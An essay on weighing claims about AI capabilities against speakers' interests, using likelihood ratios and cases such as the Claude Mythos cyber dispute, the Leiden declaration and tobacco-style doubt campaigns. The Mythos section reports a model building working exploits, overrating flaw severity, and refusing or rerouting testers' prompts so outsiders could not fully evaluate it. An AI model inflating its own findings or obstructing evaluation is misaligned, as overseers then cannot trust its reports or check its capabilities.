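Checking a claim before asking about the speaker's motives is good advice for anyone who can see the evidence. People judging a claim about AI capabilities often can't, and have only the speaker's word. It then makes sense to ask whether the speaker would make the claim even if it were false.

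### How much an interest takes off

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's new model can do some task. If the model can do it, the company will announce a success 95 per cent of the time. If it can't, the company will still announce one 50 per cent of the time, because staff misread results or pick the flattering ones. The likelihood ratio of an announcement is 95/50, or 1.9, which raises the probability to only 32 per cent. If a more careful company would announce a false success only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 83 per cent.

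| Chance of announcing a success that isn't real | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an announcement | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even in the bottom row, where the company would announce a success whatever happened, the probability stays at the prior of 20 per cent. It would fall lower only if the company were more likely to announce a success when there wasn't one than when there was, which would be strange. A speaker's interest can therefore be a reason to ignore an announcement, but not to believe the opposite.

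When a company reports its own test results, a missing score is much stronger evidence than a published one. If it publishes its scores on nine tests but leaves out a tenth that all its rivals quote, it probably did badly on the tenth.

The chance that an announcement is false depends on the claim as well as the speaker, because people are more careful when others can check their claims. Anthropic had the same financial interest in the Riemann proof as in Alpöge's story of how he and Claude found it, but outsiders could check only the proof. Someone judging the two claims could reasonably put the chance of a false announcement at 5 per cent or less for the proof and much higher for the story.

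### Statements against interest

A statement that harms the person making it deserves more weight than one that helps them. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true.

Suppose that if a company's model fails at a task, there is a 30 per cent chance the company will say so, and if the model doesn't fail, there is a 1 per cent chance the company will say it does. An admission of failure then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises a judge's probability that the model fails from 50 to 97 per cent. The admission is strong evidence even though the company usually keeps quiet about its failures, because it would almost never admit to one that hadn't happened.

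Sébastien Bubeck made a mild statement against his own interest when he said that OpenAI's model had invented nothing fundamentally new in its unit distance proof. Critics also make such statements. Thomas Bloom, who had embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, helped confirm the same proof seven months later.

You need to know what a speaker wants to recognise when a statement is against their interest. A company that says its model isn't ready loses sales. If it says the model is too dangerous to release, it still loses sales that quarter, but it may impress investors and governments.

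### What each side stands to gain

Promoters most obviously stand to gain investment and sales. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reported in June 2026 that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and Anthropic were moving towards stock market listings, with OpenAI thought to be close behind. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, said the leading companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investors. Researchers also gain status from building something historic, even if they own no shares.

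Critics can gain readers, book sales, speaking fees and a reputation for not being fooled. Some belong to a profession that AI may make less valuable, and others sell a rival product. Anyone on either side who has publicly held a view for ten years wants it to turn out right.

A dispute between two interested parties isn't automatically a tie, because interests of different strengths don't cancel out. Suppose the company that announces half of its false successes announces a new success, and a critic denies it. The announcement has a ratio of 1.9. The critic denies 90 per cent of false claims and 60 per cent of true ones, so the denial has a ratio of 60/90, or two thirds. If the two statements are independent, together they raise the prior from 20 per cent to 24 per cent. If the critic denied only 10 per cent of true claims, the two statements would instead lower the prior to 5 per cent.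 Even if they cancelled exactly, the judge would be back at 20 per cent, not at even odds.

### Experts who speak strategically

The hard part of this arithmetic is estimating how often a speaker would make the claim if it were false. Philosophers who study testimony have often avoided this by starting with the example of a stranger who gives you directions. The stranger wants to inform you, isn't an expert, and gives you no special reason for doubt.

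Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that lessons from such cases don't carry over to what he calls "strategic expertise contexts". A conversation belongs to this class if it meets four conditions:

- Both parties know that one of them knows much less about the subject.
- The gap exists because the other is an expert.
- Their interests don't fully align.
- The difference in interests gives the non-expert at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

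Guerrero's examples include a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck, and a scientist who wants a grant. An AI company briefing an official also has an interest in what the official believes, and so does a professor whose field the company threatens to automate.

Guerrero points out that expertise makes testimony worse in one respect. An expert is more likely to know the truth, but the listener is less able to notice when the expert says something implausible, and will struggle to find confirmation from anyone who isn't also an expert. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that non-experts must accept an expert's judgement over their own if they have good grounds to trust the expert's sincerity. Guerrero asks what they should do without such grounds. Lacking grounds for trust is different from having grounds for distrust, and he suggests it is the usual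 situation.

Guerrero notes that a speaker can sometimes manipulate people with a carefully chosen set of true statements. For example, a company can publish its model's six best results out of twenty, and a critic can collect screenshots of the same model's silliest answers. Either selection will mislead the audience, even if every item in it is genuine.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured how much an interest matters. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) brought together 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

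On most of the usual quality measures, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others. They were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A reader who checked only whether a study followed the rules would therefore have missed the bias. A company can follow them all and still compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's.

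Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 90 per cent of those that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. Independent studies would then favour half of all drugs, and sponsored studies, at 1.27 times that rate, would favour about 64 per cent. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, sponsored studies favour 37 per cent of those drugs. The likelihood ratio of a favourable study then falls from 9 to about 2.4, so a judge's confidence that the drug works should fall from 90 to 71 per cent.

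That is close to the worst case. Some of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, and those extra favourable results would be correct. Either way, a sponsored study is still evidence, and someone judging a claim loses a lot of information by ignoring it.

The bias surely runs in the same direction in AI, but its size may differ. AI companies have more freedom than drug companies, because they often choose the test, run it and decide whether to publish, without having to register it with a regulator first. But customers can try a released model the next day, whereas a patient can't tell whether a pill has lowered their risk of a stroke. The review covers formal studies, so a launch post or a newspaper column probably deserves a larger discount. It includes no estimate of how much critics' interests bias their conclusions.

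### Was Claude Mythos advertising?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a leap forward in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

Many people thought this was a stunt. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier among them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's "thousands" of severe flaws were an extrapolation from 198 manually reviewed reports. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90 per cent of those reports.

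A random sample of 198 reports would measure the rate of agreement to within about four percentage points, so the sample size is less of a problem than it sounds. How Anthropic chose the reports matters more, as does whether reviewers it hadn't hired would have agreed.

On the other side, foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* argued that a company that spends over $1 billion on a model and then doesn't release it gives up a lot of revenue, which seems an expensive way to create hype. This has some force, but Anthropic wanted large companies and governments as customers, and they were the most likely to be impressed, so withholding the model was only partly against its interest.

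Neither argument about motives could show what the model could do, but outsiders soon tested it. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed another attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

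The institute doesn't sell AI models. It might gain influence if AI looks dangerous, but it stated clearly that its simulated networks had no defenders, so it couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models exploit a weakness once they know about it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the AI companies themselves. Epoch AI also found that some published comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, which is an innocent reason for the claim that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5.

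Anthropic's most striking figure came from a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Mythos produced a working attack in 181 of 250 trials, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in two. Anthropic had switched off some of Firefox's defences and started each trial from a crash that someone had already found. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Mythos could break into 72 per cent of browsers or other systems.

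Anthropic's statements were advertising, but the claim about exploiting weaknesses was also true. People who called it marketing identified a motive for the claim and wrongly treated that motive as proof that it was false.

The claim about finding weaknesses is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free computing credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Mozilla had little to gain from telling users about so many flaws in its browser,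 so its report is stronger evidence than a partner's praise would be.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. In May Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's code, and his team accepted one, of low severity. Posting as bagder, he concluded in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability* that the hype so far was "primarily marketing". Stenberg has interests too. etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* reports that he was partly trying to provoke people into running more AI on curl to prove him wrong. His team had already used other AI tools to help clear out two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been few left to find. In the same article he said that AI tools are far better at this work than traditional ones. Someone trying to deflate AI hype has little reason to say that, so it is some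 of the best testimony in the dispute.

Anthropic's numbers fared worst on severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers may prefer to see their own mistakes as minor, but some gave reasons that anyone in the field can check. For example, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal password.

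A judge can apply these corrections to Anthropic's total. By late May, Mythos had estimated that 6,202 of its findings in open-source software were high or critical. Outside reviewers had confirmed about 91 per cent of the findings they checked. Multiplying by that share, and by 51.3/91.5 to account for the maintainers' ratings, gives an estimate of about 3,200. The real number is probably lower, because Anthropic is unlikely to have sent the reviewers a random selection. "Thousands" could still be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the announcement implied.

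By November critics had turned to repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's latest count: Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and its public ledger showed 217 fixed, or about 0.6 per cent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and may benefit if a rival source looks bad. This interest hardly matters for the count, because anyone can repeat it from Anthropic's ledger. It matters more for his conclusion that the findings are "underwhelming", since a real and serious flaw can still wait months for a volunteer to fix it.

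Anthropic had also begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Stenberg analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from the company and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, but his result suggests that the 91 per cent figure applied to Anthropic's better candidates.

Outsiders have sometimes been unable to make such checks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. These restrictions may well be justified as safeguards against misuse, but they leave anyone judging the model's capabilities more dependent on Anthropic's word.

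### The mathematicians' letter

On 2 June 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI announced its unit distance proof, a group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype". The group argues that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, and advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which had over 150 signatories when it appeared and now has more than 4,400.

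Some people dismissed the letter as gatekeeping. Mathematicians certainly have interests to protect, because they could lose jobs, funding and recognition if AI can do much of their work. The declaration says that credit for results belongs to "humans within the mathematical community" and never to automated systems. It also calls for public money for laboratories independent of industry, and says that results must still appear in peer-reviewed publications.

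But the same text welcomes researchers from other fields, and asks mathematicians to make their standards clear to newcomers and to stay informed about what the tools can do. It also says that AI may already have opened a significant chapter in the history of mathematics, which would be an odd claim to make if the aim were to persuade people that AI can't do mathematics. According to a *Nature* editorial, partly reproduced in Universiteit Leiden's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026), the declaration's endorsers range from deep sceptics of AI to optimists. Harris, who helped write the declaration, says much the same about its authors in siliconreckoner's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*.

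The letter warns that AI can produce arguments that look like proofs but aren't, and that companies present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Both points can be checked without asking what mathematicians earn, so calling the letter gatekeeping doesn't answer them. That charge has more force against the letter's demands about credit and funding, which would benefit the authors' own profession.

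The letter argues from interests, mostly correctly. It recommends giving press releases less weight and looking for better evidence, and an incentive to overstate is a good reason to do both. It doesn't say that the incentive makes any particular result false. The slogan "don't believe the hype" is easier to misuse. An official who took it to mean that AI wasn't really solving hard problems would have been wrong on the day the letter appeared, and badly wrong by November.

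More than 4,400 people signed the same text, and many of them share a professional interest, so their signatures don't amount to 4,400 independent opinions about what AI can do. Most could also have signed it whether they thought the latest models were brilliant or mediocre.

Some mathematicians don't fit on either side. In late May OpenAI published a video in which Terence Tao praised its products' potential for research, and Harris complained that it wasn't healthy to keep treating one man as the voice of mathematics. In September Tao announced that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had issued a declaration. It warned of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Anyone who had classed Tao as a promoter in May would have had to reconsider in September, although praising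 a tool is compatible with objecting to how its makers behave. Mathematicians who fear for their profession speak against their own interest when they confirm that an AI's proof is correct, so their word is stronger evidence than the company's.

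## When to conclude that an opponent is dishonest

A reader can discount a company's announcement or a critic's column because of the speaker's interests, without deciding whether the speaker believes it. Calling the speaker a liar is a claim about what the speaker believes, and the accuser should give evidence for it, just as a company should give evidence that its model can prove theorems.

### Five explanations for a false statement

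A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from "bullshit", which is talk by people who want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true. An executive who tells a conference that a model "thinks like a top scientist" without having looked at any test results is bullshitting in this sense, and so is a columnist who calls chatbots "fancy autocomplete" because readers enjoy it.

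Motivated reasoning is sincere, but it is influenced by what the reasoner wants to be true. People who reason this way search hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny. An engineer with shares in an AI company may do this, and so may a translator afraid of losing work. People can also make honest mistakes without favoring a conclusion. The programmers who misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial were probably just bad at estimating time. Finally, the speaker may mean something different by the same words, which was part of what happened when Weil took "open" on Bloom's list to mean unsolved.

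| Explanation | What the speaker believes | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement is false | Private records in which the speaker admits the truth |
| Indifference to truth | Nothing in particular | The speaker never checked, or tells different audiences incompatible things |
| Motivated reasoning | The statement is true | The speaker repeats it in private and acts on it, but checks only unwelcome evidence |
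| Honest error | The statement is true | The speaker's mistakes go in both directions, and the speaker corrects them |
| Different meaning | The statement is true in the speaker's sense | The dispute disappears once both sides define the word |

The psychologist Steven Pinker said that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, and called the concept "barely coherent". Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, replied in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) that a survey had counted 45 such projects, one of them at Pinker's own university. Baum calls the statement misinformation. He reserves "disinformation" for falsehoods meant to deceive, and accepts that "as far as I know" may well have been true. Lying seems the least likely explanation, because a liar would hardly choose a claim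 that anyone could refute with a web search. Honest error and indifference to the truth both fit. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether Pinker looked for such projects before he spoke and what he said after seeing the list.

### How much evidence a charge of lying needs

Lying and motivated reasoning are hard to tell apart from outside, because both produce false claims that favour the speaker. Suppose a company has made a false statement about its model, and we start with a 5 per cent chance that it lied, 35 per cent that it fooled itself and 60 per cent that it made an honest mistake. For simplicity, these figures leave out the possibilities that the company didn't care whether the statement was true or meant something different by it.

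The judge then learns three things. First, the mistake favours the company, which would happen in 95 per cent of cases of lying or motivated reasoning and in half of cases of honest error. Second, the company leaves the statement uncorrected after seeing clear evidence against it, as would 90 per cent of liars, 80 per cent of motivated reasoners and 40 per cent of those who made an honest error. Third, somebody leaks a message in which the company's staff seem to admit the truth. Such a message would come to light in 30 per cent of cases of lying, and in 1 per cent of other cases because someone has misread a joke or an early draft.

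| What the judge knows | Lying | Motivated reasoning | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| It also favours the company | 7% | 49% | 44% |
| The company won't correct it | 10% | 62% | 28% |
| A private message seems to admit the truth | 77% | 16% | 7% |

At the third row, the chance that the company lied is only one in ten, though many people would already call it a liar. The evidence up to that point mostly supports motivated reasoning, which is a good reason to check the company's next statement carefully. But someone who reasons this way believes the conclusion, so they aren't lying. Motivated reasoning is also so common that if it counted as lying, a large share of the people on both sides of any dispute about AI would be liars, probably including the accuser.

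### What an early accusation costs

Honest error is very common in this subject. Kevin Barreto withdrew his claim about problem 333 days before he helped to solve problem 728. Anyone who dismissed him as a fraud on 26 December would have had a poor reason to ignore what he posted in January.

Deciding that an opponent is dishonest also limits what you can learn from them. If a critic decides that a company would publish a persuasive case whether or not its model worked, the critic will assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to everything the company publishes and will have no reason to read even a correct proof. A promoter who decides that all critics are professors afraid of losing their jobs has the same problem. Both beliefs are very hard to correct, because most of the evidence against them would have to come from the people being ignored.

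Accusing people of dishonesty too early tends to make them less willing to say things against their own interest, because the accuser will quote any concession as a confession. Sébastien Bubeck could play down the originality of OpenAI's unit distance proof without much risk, but he might have kept quiet if a crowd had been waiting for evidence that the whole result was a fraud.

The action threshold from earlier applies here. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as leaving a liar unaccused, an accuser should be at least 90 per cent sure, and even the private message in the table raises the probability of dishonesty to only 77 per cent. Refusing to rely on the company's word has a much lower threshold, because a mistake there does little harm. A critic can also make a serious charge without calling anyone a liar, such as "This figure is wrong, and your own data show it",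 which anybody can check.

The trouble with being so patient is that a real liar can take advantage of it.

### Tobacco

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. "More research is needed" became a standard line, which was clever because honest scientists often say the same thing.

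A 1969 tobacco company memo, quoted in *Tobacco industry playbook*, contains the words "Doubt is our product". Whistleblowers and legal settlements brought such papers to light. They are strong evidence because they record what the companies were trying to do, which wishful thinking about the health data would not explain. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in the first 25 years after their settlement. In a smaller example from the software business, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes internal memos in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives admitted that DR-DOS, a rival to their own operating system, was better. Microsoft later paid the owners of DR-DOS an estimated $275 million to settle claims about how it had competed.

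Treating the tobacco companies' doubts as sincere for twenty years would have been a terrible mistake. Suspecting deceit would have given officials a reason to stop waiting for the industry to agree. But they didn't need to prove it before acting, because the medical evidence against smoking didn't depend on what the executives privately believed.

Even without access to private documents, a judge can ask a doubter what result would convince them. Someone who sincerely wants more research can usually name a study that would change their mind, while someone who wants delay has a reason to stay vague, or to ask for another study when the first one arrives. An evasive answer is some evidence of bad faith, though plenty of honest people have never thought about what would convince them.

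### Doubt about superintelligence

In 2018 Baum argued that companies could use doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, in the same way. Some of the world's largest corporations were developing AI and might want to avoid regulation. They could quote the many computer scientists who already had honest doubts. The uncertainty would also last, because nobody can study superintelligence before it exists, whereas doctors could study smokers.

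Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. In 2018 he found only hints of politicised scepticism, some from academics who feared that grand predictions would bring another collapse in funding, and others from technology executives. He noted that the sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and that companies might instead profess concern to look responsible.

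There is now a great deal of advertising, but it is odd evidence for his theory. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for November's American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes rules it thinks would constrain AI, had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Public First Action, which wants safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic. Leading the Future funded one advert praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The groups backed by Anthropic's money also changed their tone about Trump to suit the voters.

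None of those adverts mentions AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to campaign on whatever voters cared about, as the cryptocurrency industry had done two years earlier. An advert like this may hide its funder's motive, but it can't spread doubt about superintelligence without mentioning it.

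Some of the other tactics were plainly deceptive, if the reporting is right. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that influencers were offered $5,000 a video, on behalf of the fund's sister organisation, Build American AI, to present Chinese AI as a threat. A contractor for Build American AI used fake AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. The fund replied that it hadn't known and had dropped the supplier. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the same organisation to two X accounts that seemed to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer". Both began posting about AI on the same day, and the second, which posed as a frightened opponent of AI, used violent language. Whoever ran that account deceived readers about who was speaking, whatever the merits of the posts.

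The industry's opponents face a similar charge. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* accuses a network of San Francisco activists of creating Humans First, a supposedly grassroots conservative group that protests against data centres. The Dossier is openly partisan, but by its account a columnist on the other side accepts that such activists started the group and handed it over to conservatives, and sees this as ordinary coalition-building. Anyone who objects to hidden sponsors should object to them here too, though the protesters may be entirely sincere.

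OpenAI's denials show how a statement can mislead without being a lie. The company told reporters it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and had not funded it. But OpenAI's president had given the fund $25 million, and its head of global affairs had helped set it up. Obsolete quotes a policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely treat the fund's wishes as OpenAI's. The denial may be true if "OpenAI" means the company's own money and decisions. A careful reader would want to know whether the company expected its audience to understand it that way.

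President Trump made the clearest political use of doubt about superintelligence in September 2026, when he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and compared it to warnings about climate change. Celebitchy's *Trump doesn’t want AI to be regulated at all* reproduces the posts. They fit Baum's category of politicised scepticism well, since Trump was defending the industry's growth against regulation. It is quite possible that he also believes what he wrote. A weakness of the category is that it sorts statements by their purpose, so a judge can't use it to tell whether the speaker is lying.

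### What the private record shows about sincerity

The tobacco executives' private papers contradicted what they told the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the AI industry's private papers available, and those don't show the same contradiction. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Sam Altman sent to Musk in May 2015, before they founded the company. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and he suggested that someone other than Google should do it first. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in 2017 two other founders warned Musk that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". These messages suggest that the founders took AGI seriously, because people who regard it as a sales pitch have little reason to quarrel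 in private about who will control it.

The doubters were often sincere as well. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified at the trial that before ChatGPT most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, so its staff had no obvious reason to fake their doubts. Anyone who attributed their scepticism to corporate strategy would have been wrong about most of them.

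Kayser-Bril makes the opposite accusation, that AI companies manufacture fear. On this account, executives talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination, and will trust only the companies to control the technology. One piece of evidence is that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it. WSOC-TV's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* reports that the judge in Musk's case noticed a similar tension, that Musk warns of the risks while building an AI company.

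Behaviour like this is a fair reason for suspicion, but it fits sincere belief about as well. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and unstoppable may well want to build it before a rival does, and Altman made that argument to Musk privately, years before there was a product to advertise. The industry did not invent the fear, either. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) argued that it began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology tycoons took it up later. The post was answering the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose argument relied on the fear having come from Silicon Valley. The companies may still have found the fear useful. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document showing that they don't believe in the danger, and guesses that executives simply saw the power of the story.

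A document would prove either version of the tobacco charge if it showed that a company was privately convinced superintelligence was near while paying people to deny it, or privately convinced it was nonsense while warning the public. None of these accounts contains such a document, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. Ezell and Bucknall point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI companies often control how anyone produces and shares information about their systems' risks, and may have incentives to hide or distort it. Suppose someone assessing the charge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden scheme, and a 20 per cent chance that the Musk case would have exposed it if there was one. Finding nothing should lower the probability of a scheme only to about 8 per cent.

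### Dreyfus and the AI laboratories

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, spent the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Paul Armer, who had hired him, expected an impartial review of AI research but received "Alchemy and AI", a paper that compared the field to the attempt to turn base metal into gold. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had given Dreyfus a good target when he predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new theorem.

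Dreyfus was right that those forecasts would fail. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than forecast. He was also largely right to reject the way AI researchers then pictured the mind. They assumed that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to symbols, while he argued that most skill consists of sizing up a situation without rules one could state. By the early 1990s many researchers had come to agree with him, and the neural networks that dominated AI after 2012 learn from examples instead of following rules about the world written by a programmer.

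Dreyfus's larger claim was that digital machines could never capture the unstated background that people draw on, because it can't be put into rules. That claim looked strong for about half a century. Language models have since learned an enormous amount of this background from text, without bodies or hand-written rules, and they have produced original mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the limits he described. Alan Turing had already answered this kind of argument in 1950, by observing that failing to find laws of behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Dreyfus accepted in 1992 that neural networks could capture some of what he had in mind.

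The researchers' replies in the 1960s were often about Dreyfus himself. Seymour Papert, also at MIT, called a third of Dreyfus's paper gossip and claimed that every quotation in it had deliberately been taken out of context. Simon accused Dreyfus of playing politics with RAND's name and called the work "garbage". Dreyfus remembered that colleagues in AI didn't dare be seen eating lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with him but thought this childish, made a point of eating with him in public.

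Papert also arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and an MIT program, which Dreyfus lost. A computing bulletin celebrated with the headline that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, only that no program yet played it decently. The quarrel was partly about meaning, since he had described the programs of 1965 and his opponents had taken his description as a prediction.

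Suspicion added very little here. Papert's charge about the quotations was worth checking, and anyone with a library could have done so, but whether they were misleading had no bearing on whether minds follow rules. The harm suspicion did is harder to measure. When Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book in 1972, almost nobody in AI replied except in a few reviews. Dreyfus was partly to blame, since comparing researchers to alchemists was likely to make them less willing to listen. The historian Daniel Crevier thinks the field might have acted on Dreyfus's better points much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. The historian Pamela McCorduck had the impression that researchers reached similar conclusions gradually through their own failures and owed nothing to him. If she is right, the insults may have kept researchers from hearing a useful warning, but it isn't clear that anyone would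 have followed it.

### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that people could build molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would put molecules together piece by piece. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that such machines were impossible. Both men wanted nanotechnology to succeed. Smalley had founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes and campaigned for research funding, and Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote his vision.

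Smalley had two main objections. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. In a chemical reaction every nearby atom affects the others, so he thought an assembler would need many tiny arms to control many atoms at once. The arms would themselves consist of atoms, and there isn't room for them all in a space a few atoms wide. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. The atom being moved would often stick to the arm that held it, so the arm couldn't let go in the right place. He called both problems fundamental.

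Drexler and his colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two partners, so one can be fixed to a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. They accepted that sticky fingers would be a problem in some reactions, but saw no reason to think they would be in all. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which builds proteins from smaller molecules in living cells. It has neither problem, so neither can rule out all molecular machines.

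They also challenged Smalley's arithmetic. He had supposed that an assembler places a billion atoms a second, a rate at which one machine would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon (6 × 10²³ atoms). Drexler had proposed a million a second, because at the faster rate the machine would overheat and fall apart. They wrote that a thousandfold difference suggested "at best an inadequate grasp of the proposal". The words "at best" left open the possibility that Smalley was being dishonest.

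In April 2003 Drexler published an open letter accusing Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. The two debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, in a feature introduced by Rudy Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley began by apologising for any offence. He agreed that the fingers he had described couldn't work, and that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. The Foresight Institute was quick to record this concession. Smalley then asked the much better question of what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead, since enzymes work in water and living things can't make steel or silicon crystals.

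Drexler's accusation did some good because readers could compare Smalley's account with a published proposal, and Smalley dropped the part that didn't match. The charges about motives and harm were less productive. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* reproduces Drexler's claim that Smalley had spent years calming the public by "issuing false denials". Drexler also said that the "dangerous illusion" that assemblers were infeasible had held back American research and confused the discussion of real security risks. Smalley answered that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". After giving a talk, he had read essays by school pupils, nearly half of whom thought self-replicating robots were possible. He feared that such stories would make nanotechnology lose public support.

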